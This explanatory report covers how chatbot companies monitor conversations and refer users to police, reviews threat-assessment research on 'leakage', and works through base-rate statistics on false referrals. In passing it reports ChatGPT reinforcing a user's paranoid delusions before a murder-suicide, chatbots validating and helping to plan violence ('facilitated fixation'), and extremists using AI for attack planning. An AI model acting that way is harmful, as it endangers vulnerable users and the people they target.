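# Using AI Chat Logs to Prevent Violence: The Evidence and the Civil Liberties Costs

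## How a private conversation with a chatbot reaches the police

Companies that run AI chatbots scan users' conversations for signs of planned violence. Software flags conversations, employees read some of them, and in a small number of cases the company reports the user to the police without being asked. This kind of report is called a referral. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, both make referrals. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faced a felony charge after she told Claude about her violent ideas.

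In February 2026, a person whose account OpenAI had suspended without telling the police killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Governments have since argued over whether to require, limit or ban referrals to the police. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) discusses this case alongside the Florida one. A company that keeps conversations private may fail to prevent a killing, but one that passes them on may expose someone to investigation who wrote threatening words and prepared nothing. The dispute is about whether chat data helps to stop attacks, and how much its use harms people who would never attack anyone.

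Most of the argument concerns lone-actor violence, attacks that one person plans and carries out without direction from a group. Chat logs are appealing in large part because a lone attacker has no accomplices whose messages the police could intercept.

### What people tell chatbots

ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2, 2026, according to a statement by OpenAI's Adam Fry that the research firm Sacra recorded. That is about a third more than in February, when OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported a little over 900 million.

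Much of what these people type is mundane. Elfsight, a software vendor, puts the non-work share of consumer use at 73%, but that category includes both recipes and confessions. Better evidence on intimacy comes from people who have read or studied the conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a former reviewer who felt that she read people's diaries for a living. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts how OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users, followed 981 people for a month, and found more emotional content in the heaviest users' conversations.

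In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive wrote that a ChatGPT account may be "one of the most personally sensitive accounts you'll ever have" and argued that the law should protect what people tell an AI as it protects what they tell a doctor or a lawyer (Altman, 2025). He made exceptions in the same post, saying that automated systems would watch for serious misuse and that staff might read conversations that involve threats to someone's life or plans to harm others.

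A threat typed to a chatbot differs from one posted on social media. Cheon and colleagues point out that the writer has neither addressed it to a particular person nor posted it for others to read. But the text is stored on a company's servers, where software and reviewers can access it.

### From the message to the police

Cheon and colleagues divide the process into conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. In an invented example, a man who has lost his warehouse job writes to ChatGPT late one night that his former supervisor has ruined his life, that he knows what time the supervisor locks up, and that his father's rifle is still in the garage. He could be planning a murder, drunk and miserable, or writing a short story.

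The first safeguard is ChatGPT's own reply to him. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), still the company's fullest account of its system, describes training the model to refuse instructions, tactics and planning that could enable violence while still discussing violence as history, news or fiction. Since May, the model has also been able to draw on earlier chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that a separate model writes and the company keeps for a limited time. If the man started a new chat next week and asked how the warehouse's alarm works, a note about the rifle could change the reply.

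OpenAI measured a 52% improvement in safe responses on test cases where a risk of harm to others emerged across several conversations. The tests scored the model's replies in conversations written to resemble high-risk situations, so they do not show whether the system can distinguish a future attacker from someone who is upset but won't attack anyone.

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

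**Detection.** Separate software meanwhile examines the conversation for signs that the user has broken the rules or may do harm. OpenAI lists several tools:

- Classifiers are programs that developers train on labelled examples to sort text into categories, usually by giving it a score.
- Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering, so they can weigh a message against what surrounds it.
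- Hash-matching compares the digital fingerprint of a file with the fingerprints of known forbidden files. It can catch a familiar image but is no use on a sentence someone has just composed.
- Blocklists are lists of banned items, such as particular words.

OpenAI does not describe the order in which these tools run, or how alarming a message must be before one of them flags it. Any cut-off will produce both false positives, people the company flags or reports as dangerous who would not have attacked anyone, and false negatives, people who go on to attack without the company having flagged or reported them. A lower cut-off catches more of the real attackers but also flags more harmless people, such as novelists and angry ex-employees. The severity of this trade-off depends on the base rate, which here is the share of users who will attack someone. Among a billion people that share is minute,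 so nearly everyone whose messages the software examines is harmless.

It is less clear whose messages OpenAI scans. When the company first described its review process, heise online asked whether it scans every conversation, including those of paying customers, but had no answer when it published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. The April 2026 post refers only to detection "at scale".

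If OpenAI's software flags a user's message, a trained employee reads it along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because the software may pick up a signal without capturing intent or nuance. The reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, find a violation of the rules, or escalate the case. The company says access is limited and confidential, but a stranger still reads the conversation for a purpose the user did not have in mind.

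Whether a conversation reaches the police depends on staffing as much as policy. The Pulitzer Center story describes a tiny group that has to review millions of messages and cannot keep up. If that is still true, some false negatives will be people the software flagged but whose messages no one reviewed in time.

**Ban or deeper investigation.** If the reviewer finds a serious enough violation, OpenAI closes the account, closes any others the user holds and tries to stop him opening new ones. He can appeal. Most bans for violence end there, and OpenAI tells nobody else about a user it considered dangerous. He still has any weapons he owned, and OpenAI can no longer see what he tells the chatbot unless he comes back under another name.

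A limited number of cases go on to a fuller investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against "structured criteria" that OpenAI has not published.

The referral threshold is the level of risk at which a company reports a user to the police. OpenAI's wording of it has changed. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer a case involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026 the test was "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and the company wrote that in such cases "we notify law enforcement". It added that its criteria are flexible because a user may pose such a risk without stating the target, the means and the timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

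The hypothetical man has named a target, a weapon and an hour, but no date. Without a date, he might avoid being reported under a strict reading of "imminent" but not under a flexible one. An outsider cannot tell whether he would be reported because, as Cheon and colleagues observe, "imminent and credible" describes a degree of risk without specifying which facts decide a case.

Constantin reported that OpenAI referred users to the police over 200 times between July and September 2026, or about once for every six million of its 1.2 billion weekly users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) noted that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place. The total therefore shows how rarely OpenAI makes referrals, but not how well it uses that power. The company's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, is to cover the second half of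 2026.

Officers decide how to act on a referral. They might visit the man, warn the supervisor, seek more data or make an arrest. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), relayed from USA Today, describes a real Florida case from the company's report to the sentence. OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man to the FBI after he described to ChatGPT a plan to rape and kill his former girlfriend. In May 2026 federal agents gave the county sheriff's office two months of his messages to ChatGPT, without its replies. Police checked on the woman, who told them that he had been harassing her by phone and text and showed them saved messages. They arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and making written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation with no prison term.

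Software had scanned the chats to find danger, but by that point prosecutors could use them to seek punishment. Cheon and colleagues argue that this second use needs its own justification, even where the referral was right.

### Government demands and family alerts

News coverage often runs referrals together with two other ways in which a conversation can leave the company.

In a government demand, investigators already suspect someone and ask the company for that person's data with a warrant, court order, subpoena or emergency request. OpenAI (2026) commits in its policy on such requests to disclosing data only under valid legal process or where it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. If police have a warrant, a judge has reviewed the grounds for suspicion before the company looks up the person's data. In a referral, by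 contrast, the company itself finds the suspect, using its own criteria, among people no one had suspected. One case can involve both, for instance when police receive a referral and then obtain a warrant for the rest of the account.

Reports of child sexual abuse material follow a separate route. US law requires companies to send them to a national clearinghouse once they know of the material, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. Federal law permits companies to report threats of violence in an emergency but does not require them to.

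OpenAI can also alert someone the user knows. Parents who link their account to a teenager's may receive a notice when software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, and since July 2026 they are also told if OpenAI has shut the account over violence. They do not see the conversations. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a voluntary version for adults, available since May 2026. A user who opts in names a friend or relative, who must accept the role. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A reviewer reads the exchange, ideally within an hour, and the contact may then get a brief message with no transcript. When OpenAI refers a user to the police, however, it does not disclose whether it tells the user afterwards.

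Alerts can fail too. A report covered by Chakarian (2026) found that ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents.

### Self-harm and threats to others

Trusted Contact covers only self-harm, reflecting a distinction OpenAI made in its August 2025 notice. Conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others go to the review team, which may refer them to the police. Users who talk about hurting themselves get crisis-line numbers and encouragement to seek help. OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

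An obvious objection is that a human therapist would have to report the danger. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) makes this comparison when describing a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. The chatbot did not encourage her, but it did not report the danger either. Within three weeks of the notice, OpenAI had made an exception for minors. Altman wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities.

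There is a reasonable case for not involving the police when an adult is at risk of suicide. Suicide is not a crime in most jurisdictions, and Cheon and colleagues cite research in which patients hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they feared coercive treatment. People who expect a chatbot conversation to bring the police may stop confiding in the chatbot, and then it cannot point them to help. Cheon and colleagues therefore recommend sending self-harm cases to crisis or emergency services and referring only risks to others to the police. The same fear could stop a man from telling a chatbot about his violent thoughts toward his supervisor. The argument for reporting him anyway is that the supervisor could be killed and has no say in what the man confides.

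Some cases involve a risk of both suicide and violence against others. The Florida man threatened to kill himself after killing his former girlfriend. Axios also recalled a 56-year-old who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions. Under OpenAI's published rules, a user who poses a credible and imminent danger to another person can be referred to the police, even if he is also suicidal. But OpenAI can judge that danger only from what he types. If the warehouse worker wrote about ending his own life and did not mention the supervisor, ChatGPT would give him the number of a crisis line.

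## Studies of past attackers: what they revealed before they acted

Threat assessment is the practice of judging whether a particular person is moving towards an attack and managing that person's case. It grew out of the US Secret Service's research on people who had attacked public figures. A team, usually of police and mental health professionals, asks relatives, colleagues and teachers what they have seen, looks into weapons and recent losses, and decides how to intervene. A company that flags an AI conversation has little information beyond the conversation itself.

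Practitioners distinguish making a threat from posing one. A person makes a threat by stating it, and poses one if his behaviour as a whole suggests that he is preparing to hurt somebody, whether or not he has said so. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) cites two studies covering a total of 58 people who attacked public figures in the United States and Europe. None had directly threatened the target or the police beforehand. Direct threats matter more between people who are close, such as former partners, but Meloy and O'Toole consider them arguably the least important warning sign for the attacks that worry the public most.

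Attackers more often tell someone else about their plans than threaten the target directly. Meloy and O'Toole (2011) call this leakage and define it as telling a third party that one intends to harm a target. A man who tells his brother "I'm going to kill my supervisor" has leaked his intent, whereas telling the supervisor "I'll kill you" would be a direct threat. O'Toole introduced the term in a 2000 FBI study of school shooters, where it included stories, doodles and tattoos that hinted at violence. The 2011 definition is narrower, but many later studies have used looser ones, which makes their figures hard to compare.

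### The eight warning behaviours and TRAP-18

Meloy and three co-authors list leakage as one of eight warning behaviours in *The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment* (2012). They describe such behaviours as acute changes that are evidence of growing risk and require a response.

| Behaviour | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack |
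| Fixation | Increasingly unhealthy preoccupation with a person or cause |
| Identification | A "warrior mentality", a close attachment to weapons, or admiration for earlier attackers |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from the planned attack, that tests whether the person can do it |
| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity connected with the target |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about the intent to do harm |
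| Last resort | Growing desperation, until violence seems the only option left |
| Direct threat | A threat made to the target or the police |

Some of these behaviours would show up in a chat log. If the hypothetical warehouse worker asked how the alarm worked, that could be pathway behaviour, and if he brought up the supervisor every night for a month, that could be fixation. A first assault on a stranger outside a bar would not appear unless he mentioned it. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services notes in its summary of the list that the activities in an energy burst may be innocuous in themselves, so a classifier might not flag them even with a full log.

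The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, is a checklist that adapts this scheme to terrorism by combining the eight warning behaviours with ten "distal characteristics", which usually take much longer to develop. Three of the ten concern belief: a personal grievance joined to moral outrage, an ideology that frames it, and thinking that becomes more strident and absolute. Four concern social and working life: failure to join an extremist group, dependence on an online community, thwarted career or study plans, and failure to form a lasting sexual relationship. The other three are mental disorder, inventiveness in planning, and a history of criminal violence. Many harmless people have several of these characteristics, so Meloy's scheme treats a cluster of them as a reason to monitor someone, and a single warning behaviour as a reason to manage the case actively.

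### How many attackers told someone

Most research on leakage starts after an attack. Researchers go through police files, court records, diaries and press reports to find signs that preceded it. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, studied 170 people who committed mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. At least three coders reviewed the public sources on each person. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in *Bombing Alone*. Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) used police files for the FBI's study of 63 active shooters, people who set out to kill with a gun in a populated place. The most recent study is the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (2026), partly funded by the US Department of Homeland Security.

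| Study | Attackers | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meloy and O’Toole, reviewing earlier work | 30 adult mass murderers | Told a third party | 67% |
| Meloy and O’Toole, reviewing earlier work | 34 adolescent mass murderers | Made threatening statements, usually to third parties | 58% |
| US Secret Service (2000) | 37 school shootings | At least one other person knew of the idea or plan | 81% |
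| Gill, Horgan and Deckert | 119 lone-actor terrorists | Family or friends knew of the intent | 64% |
| Silver, Simons and Craun | 63 active shooters | Told a third party of the intent | 56% |
| Peterson and colleagues | 170 mass shooters | Told a third party of an intent to do harm | 46.5% |
| Rockefeller Institute of Government | Mass shooters | Communicated violent thoughts or intentions | 85.7% |

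Much of the gap between the last two rows probably comes from how the definitions are worded. The Rockefeller Institute counted anyone who talked about violent thoughts, while Peterson and colleagues required an intent to do harm. Even their lower figure includes a lot of vague talk. Of the 79 shooters who leaked, 44 spoke only of violence in general, and 35, about one in five of the 170 studied, threatened a shooting. The true shares could be higher, since public records miss remarks that nobody reported.

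Leakage is much more common among younger shooters. Peterson and colleagues found it in 18 of 21 shooters aged 20 or under, compared with 61 of 149 older ones, and in 12 of the 13 who attacked a primary or secondary school. The Secret Service's later study of 41 school attacks, *Protecting America's Schools* (2019), also found that most attackers had communicated their intent and that all had behaved in ways that caused or should have caused concern. Applying figures from school shootings to adults, who commit most mass shootings, is therefore risky.

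A count of leakers also doesn't show when they leaked. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* applies TRAP-18 to Robert Bowers, who murdered 11 people in Pittsburgh in 2018. Bowers counts as a leaker only because of one post on the social network Gab about a minute before the attack began. He had posted less during the preceding week and nothing the day before. Kupper, in *Scientific Studies*, describes a 2023 pilot study with Meloy that compared three attackers, including Bowers, and found an inverse relationship between their activity online and on the ground. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern is common, software that scans text may have less to analyze as an attack approaches.

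### Who noticed, and what they did

The people who heard these things were mostly part of the attackers' everyday lives. In the data of Peterson and colleagues, 52 of the 79 shooters who leaked did so in person and only ten online. Fifteen told a coworker or boss, 14 a wife or girlfriend, eight a friend or neighbour and seven a classmate. Two told the police and three a mental health professional. The Rockefeller Institute of Government found that in many cases more than one type of observer knew, such as a relative and a colleague, so the information was spread among people who might never have discussed it with each other.

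Many people who noticed warning signs did not report them. Silver, Simons and Craun recorded how people responded to worrying behaviour of any kind by the 63 shooters in the FBI's study. In 83% of cases at least one person had spoken to the future shooter about it, in 54% at least one had done nothing, and in 41% somebody had told the police. Meloy and O'Toole call the untrained witness the weak link, and write that such witnesses explain a remark away, treat it as a joke or assume that someone else will act. Matti Saari, who killed ten people at a Finnish college in 2008, had told his half-sister that maybe he should go to his school and start shooting, and she thought he was joking. A garbage collector did nothing when Sirhan Sirhan told him, weeks in advance, that he would assassinate Robert Kennedy.

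Reporting does not always prevent an attack either. Finnish police interviewed Saari the day before his attack because he had posted videos of himself firing a gun. They let him keep the gun because he had a licence and had broken no law.

The best evidence that reporting can work comes from plots that failed. The Secret Service's *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021) examined 67 disrupted plots against American schools and found that friends, classmates and other peers saw the plotters' communications more often than anyone else did. These cases show that a tip can reach the authorities in time. They cannot show how often plotters reveal their plans, because the sample includes only plots that somebody discovered. It is also impossible to know how many of the 67 plots would have been carried out.

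Researchers disagree about why attackers leak their plans, and the answer affects how a company or police force should respond. Meloy and O'Toole mention excitement, a sense of power, attention-seeking and anxiety, and reject the idea that leakers generally want someone to stop them. Peterson and colleagues see leakage as more of a cry for help. In their statistical model, shooters who had received counselling had seven times the odds of having leaked, and those who had been suicidal before the shooting had 3.7 times the odds, but fame-seeking had no such association. They warn that criminal charges may worsen the crisis of someone who is asking for help, and that a poor response will deter others from speaking. This is a reasonable inference, but the data compare attackers who leaked with attackers who did not, so they cannot show what any response would have achieved. The findings also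 raise doubts about OpenAI's practice of handling self-harm and threats to others separately, since the same person is often a danger to both themselves and others.

### The missing comparison group

The table gives the share of attackers who showed the sign beforehand. A company deciding whether to report a user needs to know the share of people showing the sign who go on to attack. Calculating that share requires a count of people who leaked and did not attack, which a study made up only of attackers can't provide.

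Five months before he killed 14 people from the clock tower of the University of Texas in 1966, Charles Whitman told a university psychiatrist that he had fantasised about going up the tower with a deer rifle and shooting people. To anyone studying attackers, this is about as clear a warning as exists. The psychiatrist, Maurice Dean Heatly, took no action, and explained afterwards that similar references to violence were common among students. Studies of attackers leave out the students who talked that way and never hurt anyone. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting*, a 2025 review, makes the more general point that many people go through the same events and show the same behaviour, but only a tiny fraction commit a mass shooting.

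Hindsight adds to the problem. After a massacre, detectives search the killer's bedroom and reporters interview his classmates, and they turn up remarks that everyone had forgotten. People who never attacked anyone don't get the same scrutiny. Meloy and O'Toole conceded in 2011 that the existing studies had no control groups and that their figures were only suggestive.

A few later studies do have control groups. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, a 2020 review of TRAP-18, describes two. Challacombe and Lucas compared 30 American "sovereign citizens", anti-government extremists, who had committed violent or dangerous acts with 28 who had committed non-violent crimes. Leakage, pathway behaviour, identification and last resort were all more common in the violent group. The total score classified 75.9% of the 58 people correctly and misclassified 14. Labelling everyone violent would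 have been right for 52%. Meloy and colleagues compared 33 terrorist attackers with 23 people whom the authorities had considered a national security concern and had managed without an attack. Half of the 18 items distinguished the two groups.

Leakage was not one of them. According to Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, who review this research, neither the study of the 33 attackers nor one comparing school shooters with other students of concern found a difference in leakage, and the terrorists made direct threats less often than the people who never attacked. The likely reason is that people usually come to the authorities' attention by saying something alarming, so nearly everyone in such a comparison group has leaked. The users in a chatbot company's review queue got there the same way. The sign that is most striking against the background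 of ordinary life may be of little use in choosing between people who have all shown it. (There is a further difficulty with the 23 who were managed, in that some might have attacked if nobody had intervened.)

Almond and colleagues' own study comes closer to the question a company faces, because everyone in it had already made an explicit threat. They recruited 257 adults, nearly all American, through an online marketplace for paid tasks, and asked them which warning behaviours they had shown and whether they had later been violent. Leakage to a third party was much more common among the 133 who said they had been violent (81 people) than among the 124 who said they had not (17 people). The violent group reported an average of 5.3 of the eight warning behaviours, and the non-violent group about two. Direct threats were almost equally common in both groups.

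However, once the researchers knew about pathway behaviour, an energy burst and novel aggression, leakage did not further help them tell the groups apart. Each of these three behaviours roughly tripled or quadrupled the odds of violence. All three are actions, although someone might do the research and planning in a chatbot.

Of the 98 people who leaked, 81 (83%) became violent, but this is weaker support for reporting leakers than it appears. In the whole sample, 52% became violent, a far higher rate than among people who type something menacing to a chatbot, and leaking would predict violence much less reliably in a population where violence is rare. "Violence" here also included pushing, slapping and spitting. Participants recalled their own warning signs after the fact, and the researchers had to discard 88 of 345 responses because people gave inconsistent answers about their relationship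 to the person they had threatened. Twenty-four of the remaining participants reported an actual or attempted homicide, a surprisingly high number for an online survey that paid $7.50. The study is good evidence that several warning signs together mean more than one alone, but it can't be used to estimate how likely any particular user is to kill.

### Leakage, diary or rehearsal

The research on leakage is mostly about people telling other people, so it is not obvious that it applies to words typed to a chatbot. Meloy and O'Toole's definition is wide enough to include a chat. They allow for means of communication "yet to be invented", and they count the diary in which Sirhan wrote for months that Kennedy must die. But they limit the term to material that professionals could discover before the attack. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a systematic review, describes a similar limit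 for the related concept of "leaking", under which third parties who might disapprove must potentially be able to observe the behaviour in time to intervene. Neither limit depends on whether the writer wants an audience. A chat log could meet both, but only because the company keeps it and has people who can read it.

For policy, the label matters less than whether the percentages also apply to chatbot conversations, and there is no good reason to think they do. A man who tells a coworker about his plans has chosen to let another person know, and he might or might not tell a chatbot the same thing. He might tell it more because it feels private, and it could replace the friend he would otherwise have told. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2025), a research network, lists a growing number of confirmed cases in which extremists discussed attack planning with generative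 AI. In a separate analysis, GNET argues that resistance from other people helps keep most extremists from acting on their opinions, and that conversations with AI reduce that resistance. The 2021 Windsor Castle attacker exchanged about 5,000 messages with a chatbot that he treated as a partner. If attackers do confide in software instead of people, friends and relatives will hear less and companies will hold a larger share of the evidence. This shift is still conjecture, but it would strengthen the case for companies to examine chat logs.

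Some people use chatbots to prepare for violence rather than to confess or keep a diary. George Sodini, who killed three women at a gym near Pittsburgh in 2009, wrote that his blog was "only for confidence to do this". A chatbot can offer the same encouragement and also answer questions. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a database of that year's plots and attacks in which the perpetrators used AI for planning. They used it to learn about subjects such as explosives and avoiding detection, to create images of the planned attack, and to refine their tactics through conversation. Threat assessors call this pathway behaviour, and it was the strongest single sign in Almond and colleagues' data.

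Pathway behaviour is also easy to disguise. A reporter for Mother Jones (2026) asked ChatGPT how to keep an AR-15 rifle from jamming during heavy use and got a detailed seven-point answer. The reporter was testing the safeguards, but a sport shooter or a future killer could have typed the same words. Unlike leaked intent, a question about equipment often doesn't show what the person means to do, so a system that looked for pathway behaviour would have to guess at the purpose or wait for the user to reveal it.

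The same Mother Jones article gives the fullest account of what threat-assessment practitioners now see, based on interviews with five of them in the United States and Canada. Andrea Ringrose, who works in Vancouver, describes "facilitated fixation," in which vulnerable people look for validation and can put together within minutes a plan they could not have made alone. Another practitioner, with psychiatric expertise, described half a dozen recent cases in which a chatbot's technical answers made insecure people feel powerful. These accounts help explain how chatbots may affect someone who is already dangerous. They cannot show how often that happens, because the cases are confidential and practitioners see only people who have already alarmed someone.

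In those half-dozen cases, investigations of the individuals uncovered the chatbot activity. The logs helped assessors understand people they were already examining, rather than identify strangers among a billion users. Most of the cases involved a risk of workplace violence in the corporate sector, where AI companies may be able to detect very little by scanning chats. More than nine million people use ChatGPT under business plans, whose terms largely restrict OpenAI's access to the content. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an industry source told Mother Jones that if someone on a work account began to fantasise about violence, there would probably be "no visibility into that".

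## Finding rare attackers among millions of users: the statistics and the detector tests

A test's positive predictive value is the share of the people it flags who really have the trait it looks for. Studies of past attackers report a different figure, the share of attackers who showed a warning sign. Bayes' rule, a theorem about probability, lets us calculate the first figure from the second if we also know how common attackers are and how often harmless people show the same sign.

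### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Suppose a company has N users, and a share b of them (the base rate) will attack somebody within a year. The company's detector flags a share s of those future attackers, which is its sensitivity, and a share f of everyone else, which is its false-positive rate. It therefore flags N × b × s attackers and N × (1 − b) × f harmless people. Dividing the flagged attackers by everyone flagged gives the positive predictive value, and N cancels out:

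PPV = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, harmless users outnumber attackers by so much that, even with a very small f, the detector flags more harmless users than there are attackers.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) examines the risk scores that American courts use before trial. It uses the likelihood ratio, s divided by f, which is how many times more likely a tool is to flag a dangerous person than a harmless one. The odds that a flagged person is dangerous equal the odds before the flag multiplied by this ratio. If one person in a hundred is dangerous, the ratio must be at least 99 for a flag to be right at least half the time.

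Outsiders don't know the real values for a chatbot, and even the companies don't know some of them, so this example uses assumed numbers. The exception is the 900 million users, which is roughly the weekly figure OpenAI gave in February 2026. The example assumes that 1,000 of these users will attack someone within a year, and that over the year the software flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then read every flagged conversation and escalate 90% of the flagged attackers and 1% of the flagged harmless people.

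| Stage | Future attackers | Harmless people | Share who would attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | about 900 million | 1 in 900,000 |
| After the software | 900 | about 900,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| After human review | 810 | about 9,000 | 1 in 12 (8%) |

If the company referred everyone who remained, it would make about 9,800 referrals a year, roughly twelve times OpenAI's recent rate. About eleven of every twelve referrals would concern a person who was not going to attack anyone. Reviewers would have read some 2,500 conversations a day, and the process would have missed 190 of the 1,000 attackers.

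These assumptions about the detector are generous. It correctly clears 999 of every 1,000 harmless people, and the two stages together raise a flagged person's probability of being an attacker about 74,000-fold. The predictive value is still low because very few users are attackers.

The result also depends on the assumed number of attackers, which depends on what counts as an attack. The next table varies the number of attackers and keeps the error rates fixed.

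| Assumed attackers | Attackers left after review | Harmless people left after review | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81 | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 810 | 9,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 8,100 | 9,000 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 81,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

The American study of mass public shootings in the previous section covers 170 attackers in 54 years, or about three a year. One thousand is therefore probably too high if "attack" means a massacre, and far too low if it includes every stabbing and domestic murder. A company that looked for all serious violence would be right much more often when it flagged someone, if its detector kept the same error rates. It probably wouldn't, because people rarely use a chatbot to plan violence such as bar fights.

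### When the software and the reviewer make the same mistake

The example assumes that reviewers wrongly escalate only 1% of the harmless people the software has flagged. That rate would be hard to achieve, because the software has already removed easy cases such as recipes and homework. The remaining conversations include short stories narrated by murderers and long, detailed rants about an ex-wife's lawyer. The software flagged these because they read like planning, and reviewers could make the same mistake. A company might well measure a 1% error rate if it tested its reviewers on ordinary conversations, because most of those are easy to clear.

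If reviewers passed 10% of such cases instead of 1%, about 90,000 harmless people would remain alongside the 810 attackers, and the predictive value would fall from 8% to 0.9%. Correlation does help slightly, because the attackers whom the software catches are probably the most explicit ones and so the easiest for a reviewer to recognise. But even if reviewers passed all 900 of them, the predictive value would rise only to 1%.

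Some evidence suggests that flagged messages are harder to judge than random ones. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the conversations of people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They used a language model to label messages for 28 kinds of content, and three human raters then labelled a sample without seeing the model's labels. All three raters agreed on 88% of the messages picked at random, but on only 60% of those the model flagged. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since a random message usually contains nothing worth labelling, but a company's reviewers spend most of their time on flagged messages.

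Errors become less correlated when the second judge has different information. A police officer can find out whether the warehouse worker in the earlier example still has his father's rifle, and the worker's sister may know that he has been writing crime fiction for years. A company usually has only the chat and the account, so the check that would best distinguish him from a real attacker mostly becomes possible after the referral.

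### Weighing a wrong referral against a missed attack

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. The system in the worked example fails that standard. A company that declared all its users harmless would be wrong about 1,000 people. The software and reviewers together wrongly pass on 9,000 people and miss 190 attackers, for a total of 9,190 errors.

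Counting mistakes in this way treats an unnecessary visit from the police as equal to a murder. Decision theory allows the two to differ. Let p be the probability that a particular user will attack if nobody intervenes, F the cost of a wrong referral and M the cost of a missed attack. If the company refers the user, it risks a wrong referral, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × M. Referral has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

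p > F / (F + M)

If a missed attack and a wrong referral are equally bad, the threshold for referral is a 50% chance of attack. If a missed attack is 100 times as bad, the threshold drops to about 1%, and a group with an 8% chance of attacking is well above it. The break-even ratio for that group is about eleven to one, so anyone who thinks one missed attack is worse than twelve needless police inquiries should, by this rule, accept a system whose referrals are usually wrong. The fact that most flagged people are harmless therefore doesn't settle the matter by itself, though critics of scanning often treat it as decisive.

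One weakness of the rule is that it assumes a referral always prevents the attack. If referrals prevent the attack in only a fraction e of cases, the threshold becomes F / (F + e × M). If they stop one attack in ten, a missed attack would have to be about 111 times as bad as a wrong referral to justify referring the 8% group. Nobody has measured e for chatbot referrals, but the case of Matti Saari shows that it is less than 1, because Finnish police interviewed him the day before his attack and he still carried it out.

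F also varies. A conversation with an officer trained in mental health harms the person far less than an armed team at the door at night, and the company does not control which one happens. The policy as a whole may also cause harm that doesn't show up in any individual case, if the prospect of a referral makes other users stop confiding in the chatbot.

The 8% figure is an average across the 9,810 people left after review, but the rule applies to each person's own probability, p. A few of them might have a 60% chance of attacking, and thousands might have almost none. A company following the rule would rank them and refer only those whose p is above the threshold. It could refer some of them even if the average is too low to justify referring the whole group.

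A probability too low to justify a harsh step can still justify a mild one. After the software stage, only one flagged person in a thousand is an attacker, which is a poor basis for calling the police but might be enough for an employee to read the conversation. Detention requires a much higher probability. Pollanen cites a survey in which American federal judges put "clear and convincing evidence" at around 75% probability, and a cost-benefit analysis by Stevenson and Mayson that sets the threshold for pretrial detention well above 50%. An 8% risk might therefore be good grounds for a welfare check but not nearly enough for detention.

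### Are people who describe a plan a special case?

A similar argument followed the September 11 attacks, over government plans to search commercial and public records for terrorists. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, repeated a calculation by the law professor Jeffrey Rosen. A system with 99% accuracy, searching 300 million Americans for the 19 hijackers, would identify about three million people as potential terrorists. Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Harper, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, added that attacks are too few and too varied for a computer to learn patterns from them.

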